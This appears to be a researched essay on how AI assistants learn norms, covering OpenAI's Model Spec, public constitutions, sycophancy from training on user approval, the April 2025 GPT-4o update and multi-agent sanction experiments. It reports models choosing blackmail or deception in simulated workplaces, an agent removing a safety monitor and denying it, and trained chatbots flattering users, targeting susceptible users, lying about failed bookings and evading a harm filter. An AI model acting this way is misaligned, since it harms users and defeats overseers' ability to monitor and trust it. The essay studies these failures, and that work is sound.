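OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that users can override only explicitly. A user can ask the model to argue one side, but the model should not infer from someone's reactions that they want a different account of the facts. The company writes that such defaults "shouldn’t quietly drift based on vibes". This counts against learning from approval, because a user who keeps rewarding agreement has not explicitly asked the model to change its defaults.

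OpenAI can change these limits, although users cannot. In October 2026 it moved its rule on controlling side effects, such as deleting files unnecessarily, from the root level to one that users can override. OpenAI recorded the change in its public changelog, and Mowshowitz regretted it. A central standard also protects only people whose situation its writers understood. The filters that classified drag queens' playful insults as abuse were central standards that worked against a minority.

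### Blandness, delay and interpretation

Kempt and colleagues warn that safety rules can make a chatbot so inoffensive that it becomes useless, which they call "milquetoasting". Under Google's safety list for LaMDA, raters were to screen out, among other things, opinions "likely to incite strong disagreement". A rater who applied that rule faithfully would remove much of what people find worth discussing.

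OpenAI tries to limit the problem by making most of its rules defaults and publishing examples that discourage moralizing. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the venture. These measures should reduce needless refusals, but they cannot teach the model which jokes a particular forum enjoys.

Written standards also change slowly. OpenAI released versions of the Spec in May 2024, February 2025 and April 2025, while Cursor's coding agent can change several times a day. Delay does little harm to a rule about weapons, because the reasons for it rarely change. Style changes faster, and in 2026 OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and left style to adapt to what people prefer. It also added a default that models should follow relevant social norms. Models have to learn those norms from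 somewhere other than the Spec, so on everyday manners OpenAI has moved some way toward the view that communities should teach models.

Someone still has to interpret whatever stays in the text. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution that needs case law, and supplies worked examples and lists of considerations for hard cases. It expects even smarter models to need these, because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help where values conflict. The comparison with case law is incomplete because a court gives reasons for its ruling and the loser can often appeal, while the model interprets the Spec anew in every conversation, usually without anyone reviewing the result.

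### Asking the public about the text

The remaining complaint is that a few employees write rules for hundreds of millions of users. A middle course is to ask the public about the rules themselves. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The organizers used Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote, and turned statements with support across the groups into a constitution.

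About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test than the other and performed about as well in language and mathematics.

In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contested prompts, and compared their rankings with those implied by its existing Model Spec. The two largely agreed, and OpenAI revised the Spec on some of the points where they did not.

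Such exercises avoid several weaknesses of thumbs data. Participants deliberately consider a rule or a case, including cases that affect other people, and the organizers choose whom to invite, so a group of pranksters cannot just join. But the company still frames the questions and decides which answers to adopt. A sample of 1,000 would also include only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, too few to show what that group thinks. Open invitations reach more people but bring back self-selection. OpenAI has invited the public to say where they disagree with the new Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

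### Rules backed by penalties

Training alone may not make a capable agent follow a written standard, even a good one. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that models can treat constraints they learned in training as optional once those constraints conflict with a goal. Their argument applies equally to norms learned from human ratings and from a constitution.

They give two main reasons. The first is that training may instill a different goal from the intended one. In one experiment, an agent learned a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and skillfully ran to the right-hand end. The second is that a model may know a rule and break it anyway. In simulated workplaces, models from several leading companies chose blackmail or deception when it served their goals, while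 acknowledging that this violated policy.

Pierucci and colleagues therefore want formal institutions around AI agents while they operate. A "governance graph" would define who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions carry a cost, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. The aim is to make compliance the agent's best option whatever it has learned to want. In the simplest case, if an agent gains *g* by breaking a rule, faces a penalty *c*, and gets caught with probability *p*, breaking the rule does not pay when

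*pc* > *g*.

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, monitors would have to catch more than a quarter of violations.

These penalties change whether breaking a rule is worthwhile for an agent that may already know the rule, whereas the sanctions in Leibo and colleagues' theory teach a newcomer what a group expects. Formal penalties also favor explicit rules, since a monitor needs to know what counts as a violation.

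There is stronger evidence that trained constraints can fail than that penalties would work. The workplace tests were simulations with 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, but they show that a model can know a policy and still break it. A penalty, however, deters only an agent that cares about what it would lose and cannot disable the monitor. Constantin reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

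## The case against training on approval

Other critics reject the premise that approval is evidence of a good answer, which both a community that teaches its assistant and a developer that uses thumbs ratings to apply its own rules accept. They argue that even if every user is sincere and the count is accurate, people sometimes approve of answers that harm them, and a system trained to win approval will learn to give those answers.

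### Where approval and interest part

Training on approval favors the way of replying that can be expected to get the best reactions from users on average, although the aim is to help them as much as possible on average. This does no harm if expected reactions and actual helpfulness rank replies in the same order. Where the rankings differ, some replies please users but serve them badly, and a stronger learner is more likely to find those replies.

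Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of what is true or good for them. In the standard setup, training raises a learned reward *r* but penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, the base model. A number *β* sets how hard training pushes. The best policy is then

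*π*<sub>*β*</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *π*<sub>base</sub>(*y* | *x*) · *e*<sup>*βr*(*x*, *y*)</sup> / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose a gardener wrongly believes that her tomatoes need water three times a day, and the base model agrees with her 20% of the time. Users like her approve of 60% of the replies that agree with them and 50% of those that correct them, and *r* is the approval rate. The trained model agrees 40% of the time at *β* = 10, 65% at *β* = 20, and 83% at *β* = 30. Between the base model and *β* = 30, average approval rises from 52% to 58%, which a developer who watched only the ratings would see as a modest improvement. If a correction is worth +1 to the gardener and agreement is worth −1, the average benefit falls from 0.6 to −0.67 over the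 same range.

How much damage training on approval does depends on the base model. If the model almost never agrees with a user's mistake, training has little agreement to amplify. But when training optimizes strongly for approval, a few flattering replies with extremely high approval can outweigh a general preference for corrections.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one, and had the models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions as the number of candidates grew, and less common on the rest. Optimizing for approval can therefore push a model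 toward the truth or away from it, depending on what people reward.

The researchers also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message judges the reply, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer replies that agree with it. Users who rate their own conversations always judge replies to their own messages, whereas paid raters often judge replies to messages someone else wrote.

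### What sincere people approve of

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. A single conversation with the sycophantic version left participants about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet participants across the experiments trusted the sycophantic replies more and rated them as better. In the paper's 2025 preprint, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% higher and their own likelihood of using the model again 13% higher.

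These experiments compared two kinds of reply, which the ratings of Claude conversations discussed earlier could not do. They are less conclusive about harm, because some of the 800 people with real conflicts may have had nothing to apologize for. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd had already judged the participant's side wrong.

The user's interest is easier to measure in shopping. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that advised simulated shoppers who could not see the products' features. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. As the researchers trained the chatbot on shoppers' immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily but the average score fell below zero, so the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed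 that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Those shoppers all lacked the same information, so the same false claim could work on any of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also studied what happens when only a few users are susceptible. They wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. Users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drinking or theft, asked for help with a booking, wondered whether to try something harmful, or asked political questions.

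The chatbot began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with ordinary safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then updated the chatbot with a method that learns from separate good and bad examples. They repeated the cycle with new conversations from the updated chatbot.

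When all the simulated users rewarded bad behavior, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was clever, and advised her on how to avoid detection. When the booking tool failed, it claimed success, carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the customer out of the trip. It left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. Problematic behavior also rose significantly in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

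Most people do not want a therapist to encourage their addiction, so Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users reward encouragement, while the other 98% rewarded honest advice. Notes on the 2% described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage these users' addictions and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

The arithmetic explains why a small minority is enough. If the chatbot can recognize a type of user *c*, its average reward is

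Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *P*(*c*) · *E*[*R* | *c*],

and it can raise each term separately. How common a type is, *P*(*c*), affects how quickly the chatbot learns about it but not which reply to that type scores best. If the chatbot cannot tell users apart, the numbers protect them better. With 2% of users susceptible, manipulating everyone pays only if the reward gained from each susceptible user is more than 49 times the reward lost from each of the others.

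Hiding the notes did not reliably prevent targeting. In follow-up tests where half the users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to identify them from their messages alone. When favorite color was the only difference between the groups, it learned to manipulate users who liked red. In the hardest version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot needed a second turn to tell them apart. It made more mistakes in this version, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with others. A paid rater who judges other people's conversations is harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the rater and can use only tricks that work on raters in general.

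### Safeguards that changed the form of the problem

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. Even at 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, although they improved the chatbot's scores on public safety tests.

The researchers then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried a general instruction, a constitution-like list of principles, and a five-point harm scale. Another version used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to steer customers away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed much of this steering, even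 though its input showed that the tool had failed and its instructions gave hiding such errors as an example of deception.

Ordinary tests would have missed the problem too. The trained chatbots scored about the same as the original on most public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. When the researchers let a trained chatbot reason privately, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

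The experiments used simulated users, so they don't show how often this would happen in practice. Williams and colleagues decided which users were susceptible and what those users would reward. Their booking tool always failed, and in the advice task, users who chose the harmful option then had a good experience. Every conversation received a score, whereas users of live systems rate very few. Companies also combine users' ratings with other signals, which might suppress a strategy that works on one user in fifty. The researchers claim only that such behavior can emerge under plausible conditions. They expect better training methods to make the behavior more effective, but their own attempts at training over conversations of up to ten turns were unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

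### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented case with real users is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI published two accounts of the update within about a week of its release.

In the longer account, OpenAI says that several reward signals score a model's answers during training for things like correctness, safety, consistency with the Model Spec and whether users like them. The April update combined the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with fresher data, changes to memory and other adjustments. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

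OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave each reward signal, but a hypothetical example shows how a small adjustment to them could have a large effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.1 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.3 higher on users' ratings. If ratings have a weight of 20%, the flattering answer's combined score is lower by 0.02, because 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.02. At 30%, its combined score is 0.02 higher, and further training then favors flattery.

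According to OpenAI, the new model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The model generally did well on the company's offline tests, which use prepared questions, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

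The A/B test was a poor check because it measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on these whether or not its answers help. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* relays a *New York Times* report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model but was overruled when tests showed that users kept coming back.

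The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and users' feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to let problems with personality, deception or reliability block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give expert testers' impressions more weight, try some versions on volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its shorter account, it added that users would get more control over ChatGPT's personality and that it was exploring broader democratic input into the defaults. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

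### How much of the blame belongs to feedback

OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, so the update does not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Something may already have been wrong before April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's leaders were receiving puzzling emails in March from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT.

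Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) challenge the belief that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model, Tülu 3, abandoned correct answers under pressure less often after preference training (45% of the time, down from 51%).

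This finding may be consistent with the theory of Shapira and colleagues. Shapira and colleagues' reward models favored correction on most questions, so preference training could easily reduce sycophancy on average while increasing it on the others. Yang and colleagues also studied fixed datasets, whereas a live system keeps collecting reactions to its own latest behavior. Developers often take example answers from existing models, so a habit one model learned from approval could spread to another through imitation.

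It also matters who gives the approval. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether people comparing answers preferred the one that validated the user more. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was more validating in 28% of comparisons and less validating in 20%. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters still favored validation by 23 percentage points. In such cases, annotators in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries to study diverse values, slightly preferred the less validating answer. This difference fits the conjecture about people who judge replies to their own messages, although the two datasets also differ in topics and instructions.

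Memory can increase inappropriate agreement without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 percentage points. ChatGPT's memory could therefore have contributed to its flattery even if the thumbs ratings had been harmless.

### Waiting for a better judgment

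Defenders of feedback reply that developers should collect better reactions, for example by asking users later, once they know how things turned out. Liang and colleagues tested this by simulating the outcome of each purchase and showing it to the simulated shopper before asking for a rating. Raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating if the shopper already knows what she bought.

They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Immediate ratings were similar, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained on later feedback. After buyers learned whether their product met their requirements, the first chatbot's rating was 2.65 and the second's was 3.71. Regret, measured by whether buyers returned the product, was 64% with the first and 23% with the second. This is good evidence that later ratings can work when a purchase has a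 clear result that the user will discover. The same approach should catch a false claim about a flight booking if the company asks for a rating after the traveler has reached the airport.

Delay helps less when users never discover the harm. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Chatbot users discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version consistently rated the conversations as more helpful, and they felt more understood as the weeks went by. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social lives than users of the neutral version did (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, but users who feel less satisfied have little reason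 to blame a chatbot that seems to understand them.

That result is a problem for OpenAI's plan to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, because ratings collected over three weeks would have favored the sycophantic chatbot. In a separate study by the same team, 54.6% of 500 people who had tried all three styles also wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period corrects for disappointment that develops later, but not for changes in what users want or for harms they attribute to something else.

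### Mixing signals and listening to complaints

Developers can also combine approval with other signals. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty *λ* from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the gardening example *λ* is 0.1, which equals the extra approval that agreement receives. The researchers did not test the correction, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a model trained with it may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, much as the booking chatbot got past its filter.

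An automated judge can have the same bias as users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using grading instructions that either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect. Among randomly chosen values, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it.

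Filtering the training data also has limits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can learn sycophantic agreement from seemingly neutral preference data if a sycophantic model wrote the preferred answers. The signal was spread throughout the dataset, and training on examples selected to maximize the effect increased sycophancy little more than training on a random subset. A developer who deletes the openly flattering answers may therefore leave much of the signal in place.

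A more modest proposal is to stop rewarding approval and use disapproval only to find faults. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users' feedback helped it recognize the April problem within days. The evidence for this approach is indirect, since none of these experiments compared it with training on both kinds of reaction. The approach would remove the direct reward for flattery, but only if people investigate complaints before the model learns from them. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, users tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted that the tool had failed. Training on that disapproval would teach the chatbot to hide the failure, while an engineer who read the conversation could repair the tool. Users who are pleased with bad advice, or who thank an assistant for a task it failed to complete, will not complain, so the developer would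 have to look for those failures in other ways.

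## Whether groups of agents can learn useful norms from sanctions

The chatbots that learned to flatter or manipulate people were answering one user at a time. Norms, by contrast, are supposed to solve a group problem, in which everybody gains if the members coordinate or share some work, but nobody gains by starting alone. Researchers study whether sanctions can solve this problem by building small artificial societies of agents that start without norms and can punish one another. The agents earn points, so the researchers can measure whether the group ends up better off.

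In 2021, Vinitsky and colleagues at DeepMind built an agent to learn norms from sanctions, called the Classifier Norm Model. Besides trying to earn points, each agent predicts what its group would punish and receives a small extra reward for punishing in line with that prediction. Leibo, a team member, later helped develop the wider theory behind community teaching.

### A game with public sanctions

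The agents move around a two-dimensional world and see only the area near them. Each can "zap" another agent with a beam that reaches three squares ahead. An agent has an opportunity to sanction whenever another agent is in range. Zapping counts as disapproval, and not zapping counts as approval.

Sanctions are public. All agents receive a record of every opportunity to sanction, including who could sanction whom, what the deciding agent saw, and whether it fired. Agents do not learn one another's points or strategies. The researchers compare the record to gossip, or to a database that self-driving cars could share.

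Each agent trains its own classifier on this record. Write *c* for what an agent saw before deciding, *z* for its decision (1 if it fired, 0 if it held fire) and Ψ(*c*) for the classifier's prediction, a number between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss over *M* opportunities:

*L* = (1/*M*) Σ [−*z* log Ψ(*c*) − (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))].

The loss is small when the classifier assigns a high probability to what happened and large when it assigns a low one. If it gives a zap a probability of 0.8 and the agent zaps, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If the agent doesn't zap, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61.

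One detail of the training affects what counts as disapproval. The researchers drew 32 zaps and 1,024 decisions to hold fire for each update, but gave the two sets equal total weight. A well-trained classifier's prediction then passes 0.5 whenever agents punish a behavior more often than average, even if they usually let it pass. Suppose agents fire at 2% of all opportunities and at 5% of those involving an agent that has done no work. The prediction for idle agents is

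(0.05/0.02) / (0.05/0.02 + 0.95/0.98) ≈ 0.72,

so the classifier treats idleness as disapproved although 95% of these encounters passed without a zap.

The extra reward depends on this prediction. An agent that zaps another receives +*α* if Ψ(*c*) is at least 0.5 and −*β* otherwise. An agent that does not zap receives no extra reward.

In the berry-planting game, *α* was 0.2 and *β* was 0.4, while eating a berry earned 1 or 2 points. An agent that fires at the idle neighbor, for whom the prediction is 0.72, gains 0.2. The neighbor cannot move, and so cannot eat, for 25 steps. If anyone hits it again before its mark fades, it loses 10 points and leaves the game for another 25 steps. If the neighbor had been working and the prediction had been 0.33, the agent would have lost 0.4 for the same shot.

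That penalty is too small to stop every selfish zap. An agent that zaps a hard-working rival to get a berry worth 1 point still has a net gain of 0.6 points. In the other game, where *β* was 2 and an apple was worth 1, an agent benefits from zapping a blameless rival only if it gets more than two apples by doing so.

### Berries, pollution and a norm nobody prefers

Sixteen agents play the berry game on a map with 384 patches, each of which grows red, green or blue berries. A patch regrows faster the more patches share its color, so the map produces three times as many berries with a single color as with an even split. Half the agents get double points for red berries and the other half for green. The agents therefore need to agree on a color, and enough of them have to spend time planting it instead of eating.

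In the cleaning game, agents can remove two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if they remove much more of one kind than of the other, so agents who clean different kinds cancel out each other's efforts. In both games, agents take on the color of their latest work and can turn gray when they eat without working, which lets others recognize free riders.

The researchers ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, comparing agents that used the Classifier Norm Model with similar agents that had no classifier or extra reward. Agents with the model coordinated more. In the berry game, the leading color came to cover more than half the patches on average. The group's total points, or collective return, rose in both games, even after the researchers subtracted the penalties that agents imposed on each other. The agents fired about as often as before in the berry game and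 more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from a change in whom they punished. In the berry game, the punishment favored planting the leading color over free-riding or planting the second most common color.

But the classifier amplified whatever pattern appeared in the agents' early, nearly random behavior, so the groups did not choose norms based on how beneficial the norms were. Some runs settled on blue, which no agent preferred.

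A rough calculation shows why a group might still do better with blue than with no norm. If berries on an evenly split map grow at a rate of 1, agents who eat whatever they find earn an average of 1.33 points per berry, for a total of 1.33. An all-blue map grows three times as many berries worth 1 point each, for a total of 3. An all-red or all-green map yields 4.5, because half the agents get double points. Ignoring the time spent planting and punishing, the blue norm more than doubles what an uncoordinated group earns, but yields a third less than a red or green norm would.

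In an earlier version of the berry game, the agents also found a way to look cooperative by rapidly replanting berries in new colors, so that others would not mistake them for free riders. The researchers removed the incentive by making agents less likely to turn gray once one color dominated. The replanting is a simple case of what critics of training on approval fear, because agents were sanctioned based on their color, which was only a sign of useful work.

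### What happens when the classifier keeps learning

Vinitsky and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by changing one part at a time in the cleaning game and running each version ten times. Groups whose agents learned only from sanctions they had observed themselves earned more than agents without the classifier, but less than groups with the public record. The researchers suggest that private observation provides too few examples, which makes the learned norm noisier. A chatbot that adapts to each user from that user's reactions alone would face the same shortage. Pooling everyone's reactions gives a developer something closer to the public record.

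Setting both *α* and *β* to 0.9 reduced returns slightly. With a penalty below the value of an apple, an agent could again profit from zapping a blameless rival.

Stopping the classifier's training partway through had the largest effect. This was done in all the main experiments, after 50 million steps in the cleaning game. Agents then kept learning how to act, but each agent's idea of what the group disapproved of stayed fixed. When the classifier was allowed to keep learning, returns rose sharply at first but soon collapsed.

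The researchers could not establish why, but they offer two possible explanations. First, agents gave up free-riding quickly, perhaps before they had stopped firing at random. Stray shots would then have hit agents who were doing the work, and the classifier would have learned to recommend punishing them. Second, their weighting of the examples may have added to this problem, since a classifier that flags whatever agents punish more often than average will flag something even when everyone in the group behaves well.

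The other explanation is that the classifier forgot. Once free-riding becomes rare, the record contains few new examples of agents punishing it, and a neural network trained only on new examples can lose what it learned from old ones. Free-riding could then return unpunished.

A live assistant could have the same trouble. Once it stops joking about dead tomatoes, it gets no more thumbs-downs for such jokes, and if it trains only on recent reactions, it may forget to avoid them. Freezing what it has learned would prevent this, but then the assistant would not adjust if the gardeners came to enjoy the jokes. Mixing old reactions into each update might prevent forgetting, but it would slow the assistant's response to a real change in the norm. Vinitsky and colleagues did not test that remedy, so their results better support learning norms from sanctions for a limited period than learning them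 continuously.

### Why pointless rules can help a group

Human groups also enforce many rules that seem to do nothing useful. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, though it may mean a great deal to the people who follow it. Their example is arrow-making among the Awá of Brazil. The men spend hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips they used nine of the 402 arrows they carried. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. A machine that learned only the useful parts of arrow-making would also break the group's rules.

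Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules make enforcement legible, meaning that members can easily see whether others still punish violations. In their model, each member of a group is either a punisher, who always responds to violations, or a non-punisher. Members repeatedly meet in pairs, with one as the potential victim of a rule-breaker and the other as a bystander. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim's score doesn't change, but the victim still learns the bystander's type. Punishers lose a small amount at each meeting to signal their type. Members can leave for good and receive 0, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers, or somewhat more than half once the loss from signaling is included.

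A shock then reduced members' confidence in their beliefs. In a group where 60% were punishers, members at first held beliefs equivalent to having seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. After the shock, their beliefs were equivalent to having seen 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate was still 60%, but it now rested on almost no evidence. Before the shock, meeting one non-punisher would have lowered the estimate to 30/51, or 59%. After the shock, it would lower the estimate to 1.2/3, or 40%, giving the member reason to leave a group worth staying in.

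Silly rules give members more chances to correct this error before anything important is at stake. The simulations added silly interactions without removing any important ones, and each setting was run with 1,000 groups of 100 members. When nine in ten interactions concerned silly rules and signaling placed little burden on members, about 75% of groups lasted 250 time steps after the shock, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules collapsed more often, and those that survived lost most of their members before stabilizing.

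The extra information also helped members leave when they should. With the true share of punishers lowered to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. But when members already knew how many punishers there were, silly rules only reduced their payoffs, and groups with more of these rules shrank or collapsed more often as signaling reduced payoffs further.

### Practice at punishing

Silly rules may also help by giving agents practice. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), using a world with 24 colors of berry, one of them poisonous. An ordinary berry earned 4 points. Eating a poisonous one had no effect for 100 steps, after which every further berry earned only 1 point. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was unlikely to work out which one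 had caused the drop.

The experiment compared groups with no taboos, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. When an agent ate a taboo berry, the other agents saw it change color, but it could not see the change. An agent that zapped another lost 20 points, and its target lost 35. If the target had broken a taboo, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. A justified punishment thus reduced the group's total by 20 points, and a mistaken one reduced it by 55.

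There were 15 populations under each set of taboos, each with 12 agents, eight of which played in any one episode. Agents learned to avoid the poison only when it was taboo, because punishment came much sooner than the poisoning. They also ended up with more points than agents without taboos, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. With the additional, pointless taboo, agents learned to avoid the poison faster and more thoroughly. Late in training, they ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one taboo, although their world contained twice as many.

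The silly rule increased the group's total points only temporarily. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, groups with the silly rule did significantly better only in the fourth, fifth and sixth, and the difference in the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Once agents had mastered the important rule, they had less to learn from the silly one.

Köster and colleagues attribute the effect to a difference between punishing and complying. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offense, so practice on a silly rule carries over to an important one. To comply, an agent has to learn what each rule forbids. Agents learned to punish before they learned to comply, as this account predicts. Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more early on tended to spend less time poisoned later (correlation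 −0.79). Among populations with both rules, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant.

The researchers also placed each trained agent in a room with only a berry or an offender. Agents that had trained with the silly rule avoided the poisonous berry more and punished the offender more readily. This test is useful because it removes the influence of other agents' current behavior.

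*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, varied the number of players, the number of kinds of berry and the delay before the poison worked. The silly rule tended to help more as each of these increased, though the pattern was uneven. Some populations without the silly rule, but none with it, relapsed into zapping innocent agents on a large scale.

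The experimenters decided which berries were forbidden to these agents, showed them who had broken a taboo, and gave them large rewards for punishing offenders. The Classifier Norm Model goes further by making its agents work out from one another's behavior what the group disapproves of.

A community's existing silly rules might help an assistant learn to recognize disapproval before something serious comes up, because members react often to small matters such as how they greet each other. These studies did not test this. Neither result is a reason to give a chatbot's users pointless rules to enforce, since people already know how to press thumbs-down.

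Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system also needs to tell important rules from silly ones. A system that treats every enforced rule as equally important will compromise on all of them equally when it cannot follow them all. A gardening assistant with room for one more sentence should warn that a pesticide can kill cats rather than add the forum's customary sign-off, even if omitting either would draw the same number of thumbs-downs. The researchers also ask what happens if many machines join a human group and ignore its silly rules, as self-driving cars might on a highway. People would then have fewer chances to see whether others still enforce rules.

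### Conventions among language models

The agents in those games started with no knowledge and learned over millions of steps. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human norms before they interact, and they can adapt to one another from text alone. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether groups of language models form conventions without central direction.

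One experiment used a naming game with 24 copies of the same model. In each turn, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. The prompt included an agent's last five interactions but not the fact that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, every group agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

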